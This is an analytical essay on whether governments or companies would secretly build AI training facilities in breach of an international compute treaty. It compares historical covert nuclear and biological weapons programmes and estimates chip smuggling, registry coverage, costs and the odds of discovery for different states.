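Obeying the agreement can be valuable too. Under Plan A, everyone in the world would have access to AI systems as capable as the best human experts, and Plan A forecasts double-digit or even triple-digit annual economic growth. That forecast is extremely optimistic, but governments would still have an incentive to comply if growth were much lower. A government that cheated would already have most of what AI can offer, and could lose it if other countries found out. The MIRI draft offers its members safety but little new AI, so a government that cares mainly about capability has less to lose by breaking it.

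### Hidden chips as insurance

A state might want a hidden facility even if it never meant to be the first to use one. It could fear that its rival was cheating, or that the agreement would fail and leave it unprepared.

The earlier example valued insurance against a cheating rival at $60 billion by multiplying a 30% chance that the rival had a hidden facility by the $200 billion the state would lose if it had nothing to match it. That calculation assumes that every hidden facility succeeds. If only one in ten succeeded undetected, as the Plan A team estimates, the chance of the loss would drop to 3% and the insurance would be worth $6 billion. A hidden facility costs $14 billion in the same example, so its value as insurance would no longer justify building one.

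The state would regain its motive if it feared a larger loss. If it thought a rival's success would cost it $2 trillion, the insurance would again be worth $60 billion, and a government that believed in a hundred-year dynasty could easily put the loss higher. But its own facility would face the same long odds, so the insurance might well fail to pay out.

Declared chips are usually better insurance against a rival's cheating than hidden ones. If monitors catch the rival, a state can put its declared chips back to work without having broken any promise itself. A hidden facility adds protection only while the rival's cheating remains secret, or if the state can't count on its declared chips. Under Plan A it couldn't fully count on them, because the other side could disable them. That threat makes open withdrawal unattractive, but it also gives both governments a reason to keep a hidden reserve.

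The leading country may feel the greatest need for hidden computing power. One reader asked what would happen if governments froze development at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Chinese companies would presumably catch up during the freeze, and the United States would have given up its lead. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with more competitors tied for first place. An American government that expected this might see a secret programme as a way to keep its lead, and a Chinese government that suspected the Americans of thinking this way would have its own reason to build one.

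Insurance also becomes cheaper as methods improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, no agreement between distrustful countries could hold once someone could train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, since anyone might be hiding a few such machines. One commenter had proposed that American and Chinese officials restrict the spread of new methods and sit in each other's laboratories. A reply under AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that if those laboratories found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and each could use it in secret. The agreement would then last only if both governments were so afraid of losing control of the AI that neither would build it, even knowing that the other could do so in secret.

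## What earlier secret weapons programs paid to stay hidden

No treaty yet limits AI training, so no government has had to decide whether to hide a facility from its treaty partners. Several governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear and biological weapons, and their programs give some idea of how much money, efficiency and time a state will give up to keep a program secret. The evidence is limited because few of these governments published budgets, and some buried their plants mainly to protect them from bombs.

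### An inefficient method in Iraq

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was about to start up under international safeguards. Iraq decided to enrich uranium secretly instead. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, while a bomb needs a high concentration of the lighter uranium-235. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms follow a tighter curve, so the machine can collect them separately.

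The United States had used electromagnetic isotope separation to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it for cheaper methods and declassified much of the technology. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that an Iraqi study recognised in 1981 that the process was expensive, needed a lot of labour and wasted uranium. But the science was in the open literature, Iraq could build the prototypes itself, and the main equipment was not on export control lists. Secrecy was only part of the attraction, since the study also judged gas centrifuges too difficult for Iraq at the time.

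Estimates of what Iraq's nuclear programme cost vary widely. Davis and Kay, who both served on inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the main plant, at Tarmiya, cost $2 billion to $3 billion and the whole programme perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. Albright, another inspector, says only that Iraq's five enrichment methods together cost "more than $1 billion". His lower figure deserves some weight because he had several more years of evidence, including over 500,000 pages of documents that Iraq surrendered in 1995.

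Davis and Kay say the bombing of Osirak cost Iraq $750 million. If the open route cost roughly that much, the secret one cost about 30% to 300% more. This comparison is illustrative, because the two routes make different bomb materials and Osirak would also have needed a plant to extract its plutonium.

Iraq also lost a great deal of time. It did not hire a Yugoslav firm to build Tarmiya until 1987, and the plant was at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. When the Gulf War began, 8 of the planned 70 separators were running. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced 685 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 3%. A bomb would have needed about 15 kilograms enriched to more than 90%.

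Iraq kept its work on electromagnetic separation secret for about ten years, even though inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research site where it was developing the method. Their job was to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared. The agency could call for special inspections but had never done so, and no government had given it a reason to call for one in Iraq. Davis and Kay regard the failure to consider electromagnetic separation as a major intelligence error. Even after inspectors began to uncover the work, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had chosen this method.

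Tarmiya had its own 175 MW substation, which could supply more power than the chips in the earlier examples' 100 MW facility would need. During the war, the coalition thought the plant might be a centrifuge or missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and hundreds of people rushed to remove the equipment. That reaction showed that the site was important, and heavier raids destroyed it. Its purpose became clear only later in 1991, after an engineer from the project defected and inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying the hidden machinery.

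It is hard to say how much of what followed was a penalty for the secret programme, because Iraq had also invaded a neighbour and lost a war. The UN destroyed its nuclear plants and kept inspectors in the country until 1998. Albright considered the monitoring a powerful deterrent while it lasted. In October 2002 he warned that the inspectors' absence raised "deep concern" that Iraq was making steady progress towards a bomb. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no revived programme. Once caught, a state with a history of cheating can therefore be disbelieved years later, even when it is complying.

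Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. He had reasons to blame Israel, but the claim is plausible. If rivals sabotaged a declared AI facility, its owner might likewise decide to hide the next one.

### Digging in against attack

China built its 816 plant near Chongqing mainly to survive a war. As relations with the Soviet Union collapsed in the 1960s, Mao Zedong's government moved much of China's military and heavy industry into the mountains of the interior, a campaign known as the Third Front. The plant was meant to hold a plutonium-producing reactor inside a mountain. *816 Nuclear Military Plant*, an encyclopedia entry, gives its purpose as defence against Soviet invasion and nuclear attack.

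Construction began in 1967 and stopped, unfinished, in 1984, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010). About 60,000 soldiers dug the tunnels, and Smithsonian Magazine reports at least 70 deaths. Published costs differ by a factor of about 100. The South China Morning Post's *China rebrands cold war nuclear bunker as tourist attraction* gives 80 billion yuan ($11.5 billion), while a figure attributed to the Chinese government is 740 million yuan. The smaller figure is more plausible, since 80 billion yuan would have been more than a fifth of China's GDP in 1978. The larger figure may be an estimate in modern prices.

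Moving industry inland must have cost China far more than any single tunnel. Factories in remote valleys were far from their suppliers, customers and skilled workers, a disadvantage that lasted as long as they stayed there. But China was moving them out of reach of Soviet bombs, so little of the cost was spent on secrecy.

*China Historical Plutonium Production* attributes the cancellation to the delays of building underground. The South China Morning Post attributes it to better relations with the United States and, later, the Soviet Union, which left the plant without a use. Both explanations can be true, because a faster project would have been finished while China still wanted it. In the meantime, China had two other plutonium complexes.

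The public did not learn of 816 until April 2010, when China opened it to tourists. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier, but China had little to fear from them because it did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The plant is good evidence of how long tunnelling can take, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the risk of discovery deters states.

Iran had a clearer reason to fear discovery when it built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain near the city of Qom. It said it chose the site because of threats to its main plant at Natanz, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear program*. The mountain offered protection from bombs. Iran also hid the plant from the IAEA, but secrecy could protect it only until its location became known. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* says that Iran's inspection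 agreement required it to report the decision to build.

To hide Fordow, Iran mainly sacrificed size. The site had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that, at Iran's output at the time, those centrifuges would take two years to produce enough fuel for one bomb and ten years for five. No reliable figure for the site's construction cost seems to be public.

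Iran also kept the Fordow plant secret only briefly. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) uses commercial satellite images to date the start of construction to between June 2006 and June 2007, though Iran Watch reports an earlier phase between 2002 and 2004. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, when Western governments were about to expose it. Inspectors who visited the next month found no centrifuges installed.

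American, French and British intelligence had known about the site for several years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Because the three governments kept this to themselves, their knowledge could not discourage Iran from spending more to hide the site.

Iran kept the plant after disclosing it. The 2015 nuclear agreement turned it into a research centre under IAEA monitoring, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant*, but enrichment later resumed. In June 2025, American B-2 aircraft dropped 12 heavy bunker-busting bombs on the plant. According to *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant*, an encyclopedia entry, the head of the IAEA confirmed significant damage, and two independent analysts thought the plant was probably destroyed.

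That attack came almost 16 years after the disclosure and targeted a publicly known plant, so it was not simply a punishment for hiding one. Even if Iran's leaders had foreseen it in 2009, it might not have influenced them much. A leader who values each future year a quarter less than the one before, as in the earlier example, would give a loss 16 years away only 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

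### Disguise without digging

Syria spent much less effort on hiding its reactor at Al Kibar, which it built in the eastern desert with North Korean help from about 2001. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) says Syria put thin walls and a light roof around the building to change its outline, which would otherwise have resembled that of a North Korean reactor. Pipes carried water from the Euphrates to an underground tank, so no cooling system was visible. The American intelligence officials who gave the briefing would not say how much North Korea had earned from the project. The walls and roof can only have been a small part of the expense.

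American agencies found the reactor by tracking contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, which by 2003 they judged were probably about nuclear work. In 2005 new information pointed to one region of Syria, and the agencies found a large building there in satellite images. Ogle Earth's *Syria reactor ISIS report points to late discovery* (2008) quotes an American expert who called it "odd and in the middle of nowhere". Analysts learned what the building was for only in the spring of 2007, from dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside it.

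Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, about a month after Syria had finished the last work that satellites could see. Syria had kept the reactor secret for about six years, almost long enough to start it up. American officials were certain that the building was a reactor, but had little direct evidence of a weapons programme, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Washington had been considering diplomacy backed by the threat of force, but Israel saw the reactor as a threat to its existence and did not wait. Even if a state expects most of its rivals to hesitate, the most frightened one may still attack, particularly if the state has no nuclear weapons.

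Syria denied everything, blew up the ruins and cleared the site. The IAEA's board formally found Syria in breach of its obligations in 2011 (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Bashar al-Assad nevertheless stayed in power until December 2024, 17 years after the strike, and seems to have lost fairly little from the affair apart from the reactor.

The Soviet Union ran the largest of these programmes and hid most of it behind civilian institutions rather than inside a mountain. In 1972 it signed the convention that bans biological weapons. A year later it set up Biopreparat, an agency that developed these weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical concern. At its peak, the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology,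 counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, in addition to five military ones.

About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes. This work was useful as well as being cover, so secrecy may have added little cost, but no reliable budget is available to check this. There is also no sign that secrecy slowed the weapons work as much as tunnelling slowed 816.

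Western governments suspected the programme but underestimated its size. In 1989 the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik became the first Biopreparat insider to defect, and he revealed an effort ten times as large as American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second senior defector followed in 1992. By then the programme had been violating the convention, which provided for no routine inspections, for nearly two decades. The revelations led to diplomatic pressure rather than an attack, as one would expect with a nuclear superpower.

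If the Soviet programme employed an average of 12,500 people from 1973 to 1989, Pasechnik's defection amounts to one per 200,000 person-years, a fortieth of the rate guessed earlier for informants. At that rate, a hidden facility with 1,000 insiders would face a 0.5% chance each year of being exposed by one of them, instead of 18%. A single defection is a weak basis for a rate, the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave, and many employees knew only their own part of the work. But the example suggests that a closed society can keep a very large workforce quiet.

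### How long the secrets lasted

The table compares the five cases. Each duration runs from the start of the secret work until outsiders identified it, except the one for 816, which covers only the years of construction.

| Case | What the state gave up | Duration | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment plants | A more efficient method; perhaps 30% to 300% more money | 10 years | War, a defector and inspectors | UN inspectors dismantled the programme |
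| China's 816 plant | 17 years of tunnelling, with no plutonium | 17 years | China's own announcement, in 2010 | A tourist attraction |
| Iran's Fordow plant | Size | About 3 years; foreign agencies knew sooner | Foreign intelligence | Monitoring from 2009, bombing in 2025 |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | Little beyond a false shell | 6 years | Contacts with North Korea, satellites and photographs | Israel bombed it |
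| Soviet biological weapons | Little that outsiders can measure | 16 years | A defector | Diplomatic pressure |

These programmes stayed secret for a combined total of about 52 years and were discovered four times, or once for every 13 years of secret work. That rate, about 0.08 a year, is slightly below the lowest rate assumed earlier for a hidden AI facility and would mean a 14% chance of discovery over two years. The figure is crude, partly because it counts Fordow as a secret until 2009. Most of these years also passed before sharp satellite images were cheap, and monitors were weaker than they are likely to be under an AI treaty with challenge inspections.

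Although the rate of discovery was low, the nuclear builders had little success. None of the four sites made enough material for a bomb while it was secret. Syria's reactor never ran, Fordow had no centrifuges, and Iraq's machines had barely started. Only the Soviet programme worked at scale before outsiders understood it. These delays mattered because they left more time for the work to be disrupted by bad luck, war or foreign spies. Cost seems to have stopped none of these states, even Iraq, whose economy was far smaller than that of the United States or China.

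### Where AI differs

An AI facility would be harder to hide in some respects, because a frontier training site depends on a large power supply. Centrifuges need little electricity, and a plutonium reactor makes its own heat. Iraq's secret plant at Tarmiya weakens this argument, because foreign agencies misread it even though it had a 175 MW supply. However, Iraq had spare hydroelectric capacity, and the builders ran the power line to the site underground.

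A more important difference is that Iraq could buy the parts for its separators from many ordinary suppliers, whereas advanced AI chips come from a few factories. A state that needed foreign chips would depend on outsiders, as Syria depended on North Korea. Syria's dealings with North Korea first led American agencies towards Al Kibar.

Chips also lose their value much faster than uranium. In July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about an undeclared store left over from Assad's rule. Inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of uranium metal there, according to Liechtenstein (2026), *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. The metal could still feed a reactor nearly two decades after Israel bombed Al Kibar. Any AI chips from 2007 would be worthless by now. A treaty that stopped progress in hardware would slow this loss of value.

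An AI facility would be easier to hide in other respects. Nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove. Syria demolished and buried its reactor, yet IAEA samples taken there years later showed that uranium had been present. Computers leave no comparable traces once their owner removes them.

AI equipment also has plausible innocent uses. Servers found in an industrial building could be used by a bank, a film studio or a lawful AI service. The reactor at Al Kibar, by contrast, had no power lines to carry electricity away and was poorly suited to research, so once analysts had seen inside, they could think of no innocent purpose for it. The Soviet programme is the closest match, because the same laboratories could make vaccines or weapons, and outsiders needed a defector to tell them how much of the work was on weapons.

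Iraq accepted waste in order to use a method that monitors overlooked, and a state that spread AI training across many small sites would be making a similar choice. But Iraq's separators worked independently, so a broken one did not hold up the rest. Chips that train one model have to keep exchanging results, so spreading them out could waste more than Iraq's experience suggests.

### The programmes nobody found

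All five cases are known because somebody exposed them, and programmes that stayed secret are missing from the record. The average of one discovery every 13 years is therefore probably too high. If five more programmes each lasted ten years without being discovered, the true rate would be about half as high, or roughly one discovery every 25 years.

The record of even the known cases is incomplete. Inspectors had suspected Syria for almost two decades, but they did not learn where the 73 tonnes of uranium were until the new government told them. Liechtenstein said they had to tear down walls and crawl through narrow passages to reach it. Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from people in its civilian part. Zilinskas, an expert on such weapons, wrote that the larger part, under the Ministry of Defence, "remains unknown to outsiders".

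The fullest accounts also depend on political upheaval. Inspectors got into Iraq's plants because it had lost a war, and into Syria's hidden store because Assad had fallen. Many details of the Soviet programme came out after the Soviet Union broke up. A stable government that cheated on an AI treaty might never have to open its files.

The cases here also leave out states that decided against cheating. A government that estimated the cost of a secret plant and dropped the idea as too expensive or too risky would have left no building for a satellite to photograph and no engineers to defect. All five governments here were willing to pay, so these cases don't show how many others considered a similar cost and decided against it.

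## Which states could obtain the chips and bear the cost

To hide the 100,000-chip facility in the earlier examples, a state would need the chips, at least 100 MW of spare power, and between $7 billion and about $20 billion. It would also need competent builders and enough control over information to keep everyone involved quiet. Dozens of countries have the power and the builders, and a fair number could find the money, but very few could get the chips.

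### Why chips run out first

A rich government can raise taxes or build a power station, but it can't quickly learn to make advanced AI chips. The industry depends on a few firms, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, although China has begun to make some of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

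Even customers who buy openly and have plenty of money have to wait for chips. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, five American technology companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, and AI companies consistently say they want to expand faster than their suppliers can manage. A secret buyer would compete with those companies for the same chips.

### How many chips nobody can place

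Koopmanschap and Barten cite data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

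These are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI, which compiled the data, estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power had been sold by the end of 2025. A million would fill ten facilities the size of the one in the illustration, if one owner could collect them all.

This limit is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns the chips but not where they are, and it treats all Chinese buyers as a single group. A government could therefore hide chips by ordering their known owner to move them. The figure of one million could also be partly an accounting error. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the organisation found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, an error that had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents.

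Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated, which should make them easier to account for. By Epoch AI's count, the share held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total and that Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

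But the total is growing so fast that even a small untraced share is a lot of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all makers together had sold by the end of 2025. If 5% of the combined total went untraced, as in the earlier data, that would now be more than two million H100-equivalents.

### What smuggled chips cost

The best evidence on the price of getting chips secretly comes from China, where American export controls have created a black market. The earlier estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to reach it. One added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for the share that probably escaped notice, which gave a median of 530,000.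 The other multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters a great deal, because nobody knows how much there is. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Police arrested the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, in March 2026. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the defendants allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. It also describes a separate $170 million case from the same month.

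In the other large case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, says the company's owners may have ties to China. Nobody has proved in court where the missing chips went.

If the allegations are true, each scheme alone moved enough computing power for the whole facility in the illustration. That is strong evidence that a determined buyer could assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents under today's rules, but weaker evidence that the buyer could keep the purchase secret, since both schemes became public within about two years.

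Trade records can reveal smuggling even without an informant. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smugglers charge a high but bearable price. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. In one case, about 2,000 chips that cost $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, 4,800 chips that cost $180 million sold for $230 million. If all $5 billion of computing equipment in the illustration cost 1.5 to 2 times as much, the facility would cost between $9.5 billion and $12 billion instead of $7 billion, plus the cost of hiding the building.

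These prices come from a market in which American law bans the exports, but selling the chips inside China is not a crime, so dealers can advertise. In a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Under a treaty that China had signed, dealers would presumably have to stop advertising, and buyers would pay more to find them.

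### China's own chips

China is the only country outside the American-led supply chain that makes AI chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates 4% for 2026, using assumptions it considers very generous to Huawei, and expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027.

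A hidden facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 11% of Huawei's output for the year. China could spare that for something it considered vital. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues more generally that a shortage limits how many projects China can run at once, but doesn't stop it from giving one of them all the chips it needs.

Not all of Huawei's chips would suit the job, however. Half use slower memory and are meant for answering users' queries rather than training. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 have fast Chinese-made memory, and each is about half as powerful as an H100, so together they equal roughly 120,000 H100s. A facility that relied on these alone would use most of a year's supply.

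Huawei's chips should be cheaper for Beijing than smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's newest model, or $40,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia chips at the 2025 price of $31,000 would cost $46,000 to $62,000 with the smugglers' markup. Buying from Huawei also means that no foreign seller would know about the purchase. But Huawei's chips use much more electricity. At the power use per H100-equivalent of Huawei's Inner Mongolian site, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 210 MW, twice the figure in the illustration.

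Licensed imports could add many more chips. IFP (2026) estimates that the American rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips to China, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. This implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, far below Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates may differ partly because they treat foreign components differently.

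### How a registry would raise the price

A chip registry would restrict a hidden project's access to chips, its scarcest input. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would all have to register with a government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares this to the American rules for addictive medicines, which also track a product from the factory to the pharmacy. He guesses that the registry would raise chip prices by a few percent. At 3%, an honest owner of the illustrative facility would pay about $150 million more for its computing equipment.

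A secret buyer would pay far more, because it could use only chips that the registry had missed. If unregistered equipment sold for five times the manufacturer's price, the hidden facility would cost $27 billion, almost four times as much as an open one. By the break-even rule, that cost would deter a state that expected a modest gain, but not one that valued the facility at $500 billion.

The registry would probably deter such a state mainly by making discovery more likely. If the buyer had to make 100 separate purchases, and the monitors had a 1% chance of learning about each one, they would have a 63% chance of learning about at least one. An independent 50% chance of discovery by other means would raise the total to 82%. That is just enough to deter the state in the $500 billion example, if discovery would cost it $100 billion. All these figures are illustrative.

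A state could not easily avoid the registry by using ordinary electronics. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether much smaller training runs would be possible on consumer hardware.

#### What 98.5% leaves out

Plan A expects governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for. Public researchers cannot account for about 5%, or a million out of 20.2 million. Governments could compel companies to open their records, so some improvement is plausible.

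The missing 1.5% would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It would be about three million of the 200 million in the Plan A scenario, enough for 30 facilities like the one in the illustration. Many owners would hold these chips, and some would be broken or lost, so no single project could use them all.

The number of missing chips also depends on whose chips the percentage describes. Astral Codex Ten applies it first to the world's chips and then to China's alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two methods to estimate Chinese computing power, which give 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including some that Chinese companies rent abroad. If 1.5% of that went untracked, a hidden project would have only about 40,000 H100-equivalents. It would have far more if it could draw on unregistered chips from every country.

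#### Chips made before the registry

Monitors can track new chips from the factory, but they would first have to find those already sold. Sales records are often not enough to locate them, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else. A chip could pass through several more owners before anyone tried to locate it.

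Old chips also lack the equipment that could make them easy to track. Scher and Thiergart describe new chips that could prove their location by how quickly they answered signals from servers around the world. For chips made without a secure way of doing this, inspectors would have to visit, count the chips and install cameras, which works only if the owner admits to having them.

A shortfall would also be hard to interpret. If the records implied that a country should have 2.7 million H100-equivalents and inspectors counted 2.6 million, the missing 100,000 could be in a hidden facility, or the original estimate could be wrong, since its margin of error is much larger than 100,000. For chips registered at the factory, however, a missing serial number would be clear evidence that something was wrong.

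Starting the registry early would solve much of this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold in the latest two years would make up about 84% of all the computing power ever sold. A registry that began two years before an agreement would leave the other 16% or so to search for. If monitors failed to find 5% of that, about 0.8% of the total would remain untraced, roughly half of Plan A's figure.

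### Washington and Beijing by the same standard

The United States and China could both easily pay. The cost of $7 billion to $20 billion is 0.7% to 2% of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, and 2% to 6% of what China spends, by an outside estimate. Both would also spread the cost over several years.

The United States has much better access to chips than China. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, compared with about 10% in China. If the same shares held for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, a hidden facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use 0.7% of the American stock or 5% of the Chinese stock, so diverting the chips should be easier to hide in the United States.

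China can keep a project secret more easily than the United States, because informants run greater risks there and outsiders track American chips partly through company accounts and building permits. But the United States runs large classified programmes, so it could keep one secret too, despite its openness. A reply to AI Futures Project's announcement says that each government could probably build a covert project with more computing power than outsiders have.

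The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither has much reason to expect an attack. The collapse of the agreement would hurt China more, because China would return to the race with far fewer chips. China is also more vulnerable to economic retaliation. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Other governments might therefore find it harder to deter Washington than Beijing.

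Both states also have the motives discussed earlier, but a reserve against the agreement's collapse would be more useful to China, because 100,000 chips would increase its stock by a larger proportion. On this evidence, a treaty that monitored one less closely than the other would be a mistake.

### Other states

Russia could afford a hidden facility, although the war in Ukraine already strains its budget. It would have to smuggle in most of the chips, and *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a trade that supplies Russia as well as China. To equip the illustrative site, Russia would need about 15% of the estimated volume smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and it has a much smaller technology industry than China in which to hide the purchases. Russia already faces sanctions, so further ones would have less effect.

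Britain, France and India can buy chips legally, so they could more easily stockpile them before a treaty begins. If they cheated, their suppliers could cut them off, and their economies depend heavily on trade with the countries that would punish them. A secret facility would make most sense for them as insurance against the agreement collapsing, though all three might prefer to rely on an ally or on open models. Pakistan, with a military budget of about $10 billion, could hardly afford even the cheapest secret facility.

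Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money, cheap energy and experience of building quickly. But they depend on American chips and largely on American protection, and they have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They could also gain a good deal by complying, because Plan A would give countries like these a share of the world's computing power for joining. They seem more likely to host someone else's hidden chips, knowingly or not, than to start their own project.

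Iran and North Korea have strong reasons to want a weapon that their enemies lack, and they have less left to lose because they are already under heavy sanctions. But they can't easily pay for a hidden facility. The full cost would be about one to two and a half times Iran's annual military budget, or roughly a quarter to two thirds of North Korea's annual economic output. Iran also has more reason to fear an attack on the facility, because suspected weapons plants there were attacked recently and it lacks the protection that nuclear weapons give North Korea.

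The table compares the cost with each actor's resources. Military spending figures are approximate and are for 2024, but the figure for North Korea is a rough guess at the size of its whole economy. The companies' figure is the average planned capital spending of the five in the CNAS estimate. The judgments about exposure and motive are illustrative.

| Actor | Yearly resources | $7 billion to $20 billion as a share | Chip access | Exposure to punishment | Likely motive |
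|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1 trillion | 0.7% to 2% | Most of the world's stock | Low | Keeping its lead |
| China | $310 billion | 2% to 6% | Own production, licensed imports and smuggling | Moderate, mainly economic | Catching up, or a reserve |
| Russia | $150 billion | 5% to 13% | Mostly smuggling | Moderate, with many sanctions already in place | Avoiding dependence on rivals |
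| Britain, France and India | $65 billion to $86 billion each | 8% to 31% | Legal purchases from foreign suppliers | High, mainly economic | Insurance |
| Saudi Arabia | $80 billion | 9% to 25% | Licensed imports | High | Influence and new industries |
| Iran | $8 billion | 90% to 250% | Smuggling | High risk of attack | Military advantage |
| North Korea | $30 billion (whole economy) | 23% to 67% | Smuggling | Low, since it is nuclear-armed and already isolated | Survival of the regime |
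| Large American technology companies | $140 billion each | 5% to 14% | The best of any private buyer | High, including prison for executives | Profit |

Far more states could cheat on a strict limit. At the same cost per chip as the large facility, the thousand H100-equivalents that could break the MIRI draft's limit within weeks would cost about $70 million, less than 1% of Iran's military budget. One Chinese dealer told The New York Times of a single order for 2,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. Almost any state could afford so small a site, so preventing one would depend almost entirely on the registry.

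### Companies, and states behind them

The largest technology companies have little reason to hide a facility, although they have better access to chips than most governments and the cost would be a modest part of their spending. A company has to recover its costs from customers, so if hiding a facility doubled its cost, the company would have to earn twice as much as a competitor from each unit of computation. It also couldn't openly sell a model that was obviously more capable than the agreement allowed. A state doesn't need to make a profit, and it can use such a model in secret, for example to break into an enemy's computers.

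Discovery would also harm a company more than a state. A company's own government could prosecute its managers, seize its chips and close its other data centres, while nobody could do that to a nuclear-armed state. This risk might not deter a company whose leaders believed that they were close to superintelligence and that whoever reached it first would be beyond punishment. Even they would have to hide the project from their investors, auditors and many of their engineers.

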